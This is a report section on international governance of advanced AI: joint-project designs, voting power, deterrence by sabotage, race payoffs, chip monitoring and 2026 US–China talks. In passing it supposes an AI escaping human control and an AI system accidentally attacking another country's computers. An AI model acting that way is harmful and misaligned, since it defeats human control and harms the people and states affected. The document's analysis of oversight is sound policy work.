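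The timing could also be better than in 1946. The United States already had the bomb when it offered to share it, but no country has superintelligence yet, and Rendall and colleagues see little evidence that China is racing to build it. The United States and China could therefore agree on limits before either has a decisive weapon to give up. But the American government already wants to protect its lead. In September 2026 President Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else in AI and would stay ahead.

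## Proposals for one jointly governed AI project

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several ways for countries to develop the most advanced AI together, some of them similar to the Baruch Plan. The proposals differ on who would own the project, who would vote on its decisions and who could use what it built.

### Four designs

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the strictest design in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Their consortium of states would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would work in a heavily guarded facility, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. It would start with models about as capable as existing ones and build more capable models only after showing that the earlier ones were safe. All members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries such as new medicines. But few people would see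 the research, because wider access would make leaks more likely.

Hausenloy and colleagues set no voting rule, so it is unclear whether the smaller members could stop a project that the larger ones wanted. *Taking control* (2023) also gives the consortium the job of preventing anyone else from illegally developing advanced AI, so the same body would hold the monopoly and police it.

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest a different model in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat was an international organisation that built and owned the first global communications satellite network. In an AI project modelled on it, countries would invest and vote in proportion to their shares, while private companies would do the technical work under contract. MacAskill later drafted a treaty for such a project in Forethought's *What an international project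 to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note published as work in progress.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving development to one or more companies. People and governments around the world could buy shares in them, and the host government would set safety rules. According to *open global investment comparisons and critique*, Bostrom considers this robust because it relies on property rights, which have been tested much more than any newly designed institution. But foreign shareholders would still depend on the host country's government and courts, so the plan would spread profits much more widely than decision-making power.

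In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a network of publicly funded, non-profit laboratories in several countries. If one laboratory built a dangerous system or came under the control of people who would misuse it, the others could respond.

| Design | Who owns it | Who votes | Who may use the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive consortium | Member states together | Member states, by a rule not yet chosen | Members, once the consortium considers a result safe |
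| Intelsat for AI | Countries and companies that invest | Countries, in proportion to their shares | Members, and other countries that accept its limits |
| Open global investment | Shareholders anywhere | Shareholders, under the host government's rules | The companies' customers |
| Network of laboratories | Public, non-profit bodies | Governments together | The public, except for methods too dangerous to share |

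### How Intelsat worked

In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in space but ahead in communications satellites, and it could have built a satellite network alone. As MacAskill and Hadshar recount, it chose a joint network mainly to win over developing countries, but also to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly that served only rich countries. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

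Members put in capital and paid for the satellite time they used. In return they got a share of the profits and free access to the inventions. An American company called COMSAT managed the system and hired other firms to build the satellites.

Votes depended on how much each member was likely to use the network, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1 per cent at first and never less than 50.5 per cent, so it could settle ordinary matters alone. But fourteen important kinds of decision needed another 12.5 per cent in addition to the American votes, which required the support of at least some Europeans. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could only delay such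 a decision. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. They accepted American control for the time being in return for a promise to renegotiate later, when everyone expected the American lead to be smaller.

The permanent agreement took effect in 1973. Its voting article, which the Japanese space agency JAXA reproduces, limited any governor on Intelsat's board to 40 per cent of the votes and divided the excess equally among the others. An important decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, however few votes they had. A country with 40 per cent therefore needed at least three other governors on its side to pass or block such a decision.

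Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. It later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

Intelsat is good evidence that a leading country will sometimes share a valuable technology, and that the arrangement can work. But the armed forces built their own satellites, so Intelsat never had to share the most sensitive systems. Military uses would be much harder to keep separate with an AI that can do almost any intellectual work. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest limiting full access to a few close allies.

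The promise to renegotiate may also be harder to repeat for AI. The United States could give up long-term influence with little loss because it expected to lose that influence anyway. If AI speeds up its own development, the leader may expect its advantage to grow, and MacAskill and Hadshar accept that it would then be less willing to give up long-term influence.

America's allies have more to bargain with this time. The most advanced chips depend on ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan, and nobody can currently replace either company. But the allies could lose this advantage once the United States has enough chips or can make its own, just as Britain lost its influence over the atomic bomb after handing over its uranium.

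### What a share of the votes is worth

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. Suppose four countries, A, B, C and D, have 40, 25, 20 and 15 per cent of the votes in a joint project. A member is *pivotal* in a winning group if the group would lose without it. A member's *Banzhaf index* is the number of winning groups in which it is pivotal, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members.

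If decisions need more than half the votes, A and B can win together with 65 per cent, and both are pivotal. If C joins them, only A is pivotal, because A could win with either of the others. Repeating this for every possible group gives the following results.

| | More than half the votes | Two-thirds of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest winning groups | A and any one other, or B, C and D | A and any two others |
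| Cases in which A is pivotal | 6 of 12 (50%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Cases in which each other member is pivotal | 2 of 12 (17%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Can the others outvote A? | Yes, if all three agree | No |

The two-thirds rule lowers A's score on the index but gives A a veto. It protects the smaller members better if they fear that A will push through a dangerous use of the AI, because A needs two partners instead of one. A simple majority is better for them if their main fear is that A will refuse new limits, since the three of them can then impose limits together. As with vetoes over AI chips, A's veto favours caution only if the project stops whenever the members fail to agree.

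The index also gives B, C and D equal power, though B's share is much larger than D's. It treats every possible group as equally likely, but in practice some alliances are more likely than others. If D always votes with A, they have 55 per cent together and decide everything under a simple majority. Under the two-thirds rule, they would still need B or C.

Intelsat's second way of making decisions let members bypass the large member's veto. A similar rule here would let any three of the four members decide, whatever their shares. All four would then have equal power, so a country that paid for 40 per cent of the project might refuse to join.

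### An American majority with exceptions

In MacAskill's plan, the United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide every ordinary matter however its partners voted. According to the *Forethought series* that includes the plan, this is deliberate, because the United States is more likely to agree, and the project is less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy, if the partners have influence over only a few decisions.

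Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. These decisions include which company builds the AI, when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights, and what limits to put on its aims. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. At least six would have to agree, so any four could block a major decision.

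Without the second condition, the founders' separate consent, the United States could end up able to win two-thirds votes alone. The eight other founders would share 15 per cent of the equity, and later investors, including companies, could buy 23 per cent. Companies would not get votes. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or about 67.5 per cent of the vote. The summary of the plan includes the consent condition, but the draft treaty's section on voting leaves it out.

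MacAskill adds physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over. Half of the computers would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches to shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights, divide them among the founding countries, and require two-thirds of those countries to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. As with any split key, this works only if nobody has kept a copy.

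### One project or several

A single project removes the prize for being first, at least among its members, and in Gan's model that prize causes much of the danger. MacAskill also expects the project to have enough of a lead to pause for a few months at a critical point, which competing companies could hardly do. But someone plotting to seize power would have only one organisation to capture, and no equally powerful organisation would exist to resist them.

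Suppose that any project has a 10 per cent chance of being captured by a small group. With three independent projects, the chance that at least one is captured is about 27 per cent, but the other two may be able to stop it. Three projects are safer than one if a captured project would overpower the rest less than about 37 per cent of the time (10 divided by 27). If joint oversight by several countries reduces the risk for a single project to 3 per cent, three projects without that oversight are safer only if a captured one would overpower the rest less than about 11 per cent of the time.

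The comparison therefore depends on how well the joint oversight works and how much of an advantage a small lead gives. If Cotra is right that a lead of a few months could become overwhelming, several projects offer less protection than they seem to. They also leave the danger of accidents in a race, which is not part of this calculation.

Forethought has published arguments on both sides. Its report on coups opposes merging AI developers unless other dangers make it necessary. MacAskill tentatively favours an international project but lists the concentration of power among the main reasons for doubt. These positions are easier to reconcile if the alternative to an international project is a purely American one, since a government monopoly with foreign partners has more checks than one without them. The case for merging is weaker if the alternative is several well-regulated companies.

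MacAskill's terms for a central project include the split weights, the shutdown switches, and a rule against making the AI loyal to any one country or person. MacAskill also argues that a coalition of democracies is unlikely to turn authoritarian, because each country would fear domination by the others and demand safeguards, and because few democratic leaders want to be dictators. This argument is reassuring about decisions that need broad agreement, but the American government could make all other decisions alone, so much would depend on who led it.

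Merging may also slow safety research. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress than one central facility. They consider a compromise with fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction, though this would make security and control harder.

The most serious problem may be the countries left outside. MacAskill does not propose China as a founder because he assumes the United States would refuse, but he would invite it to join later. Countries that stayed out but stopped training the most advanced models would get cheap access to the project's AI, a share of its equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

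The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would speed up AI development at first, in exchange for more control over it later. China might see the project as an American-led attempt to win the race, and could respond by speeding up too.

### Deterrence instead of joint ownership

States might restrain one another without jointly owning an AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence if it could stop the attempt. A power could secretly sabotage the rival's project, attack its computers over the internet or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. If every power expects this, none has much reason to try to build superintelligence. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction,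 after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

In effect, each state would have a veto over the others' most dangerous projects without signing a treaty. They would not have to agree on voting shares or trust a partner to hand over power. But the veto would restrain only the race between states and do little to stop a government from abusing AI at home. It would also work only while states could still attack each other's projects.

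In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that this ability would last. Well-funded projects could use AI to repair their own software and might become almost impossible to sabotage, so that only missile strikes could stop them. A state might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that a rival was training a superintelligence there. Better algorithms could also eventually make large data centres unnecessary, leaving no obvious target. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still do not reject deterrence outright, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war and a delay would give governments time to negotiate.

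Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over activity that appears harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, but a threat that becomes believable only then might come too late.

### Whether racing serves a state's own interest

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also dispute the assumption that a selfish state should race. They begin with a game in which racing is always the better choice and change the payoffs in three steps.

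| What the state and its rival do | Case for racing | Add the dangers of a race | Add doubts about winning | Add the gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| The state races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The state holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first change reflects dangers that threaten the winner too. A state might lose control of its AI or provoke a preventive war. Even if it solved the technical problem of making AI obey, it would still face misuse and political upheaval, and laws and institutions cannot adapt as fast as software does. If development went twice as fast, researchers would have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before a more powerful one replaced it.

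The second change reflects doubts that the winner could dominate everyone else. Rivals could steal the model weights or attack the data centres before the leader got far enough ahead. A narrow lead also might not be enough to overcome another country's nuclear weapons.

These two changes alone don't give a state a reason to hold back. In the third column of payoffs, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Only the last change, which adds the benefits of cooperation, makes holding back the better choice when the rival also holds back. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too.

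That threshold is only an illustration, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose the numbers to rank the outcomes, not from measurements. In the final column, it is also still an equilibrium for both states to race, so the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model at intermediate levels of danger.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that these expectations can change. Holding back makes a rival less likely to race, while talk of an inevitable race can help cause one. Their argument supports cooperation in general, which could mean shared safety rules or joint research on preventing misuse. Each state would need some way of checking what the other is doing, but they would not need to own a project together.

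### How to find a secret project

To find a secret project, inspectors would mostly have to look for its chips. Hausenloy and colleagues would begin with cloud companies, which already record how much computing their customers use. Members would require these companies to block any training run above the limit and would check one another's enforcement. A directory would track advanced chips, and members would refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to countries that broke the rules.

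Even a very good directory could miss a dangerous project. Suppose it covers 10 million chips and inspectors can account for 99 per cent of them. The other 100,000 may be lost, broken or in a secret data centre. An Nvidia H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the missing chips are about as fast and run at 40 per cent of that speed, together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

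Hausenloy and colleagues suggested in 2023 that members ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations outside the consortium. The hidden chips would pass that limit in about seven hours. MacAskill's draft treaty sets the limit a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷, which the same chips would take more than nine months to reach. If inspectors had a 20 per cent chance of finding the site each month, they would have about an 87 per cent chance of finding it within nine months.

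Better algorithms would reduce the chance of catching a secret project in time. If the project could build an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing, it would need only about a month, and the chance would fall to about 20 per cent. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore lower the computing limit as algorithms improved. But a lower limit would cover many more computers, eventually including some that people use for ordinary purposes. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would accept as much monitoring as a ban might require.

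Inspection can also reveal secrets that have nothing to do with a violation. A state that is keeping its promises might still refuse to let foreign inspectors into a data centre that also handles military intelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider it a central research problem to find methods that confirm compliance while revealing as little else as possible.

Members would also have to watch the joint project itself. Its scientists could take what they learned to a secret national programme, so Hausenloy and colleagues propose dividing the research into compartments and forbidding departing staff to work on similar projects. A government that wanted a secret programme would have little reason to enforce that ban against its own citizens.

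If inspectors found a violation, members would need a punishment that outweighed the advantage of getting ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point but see few concrete proposals that would be strong enough. Losing AI-related trade, as in MacAskill's plan, would hurt a country that was still behind but might matter much less to one about to build its own superintelligence.

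### What governments had agreed by late 2026

In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* reported that fears of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the coming meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) called for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each country would need enough evidence that the other was also holding back, but would not have to trust it.

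The presidents settled for much less. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, which would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two countries also agreed to set up a direct channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed both commitments the next day in almost the same words (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

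These commitments provide for the exchange of information but give neither country a say in what the other builds. The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If one country's AI system accidentally attacked computers in the other, the first country's government could explain what had happened before the other retaliated. That would work only if officials had time to talk, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that military AI may give them less time.
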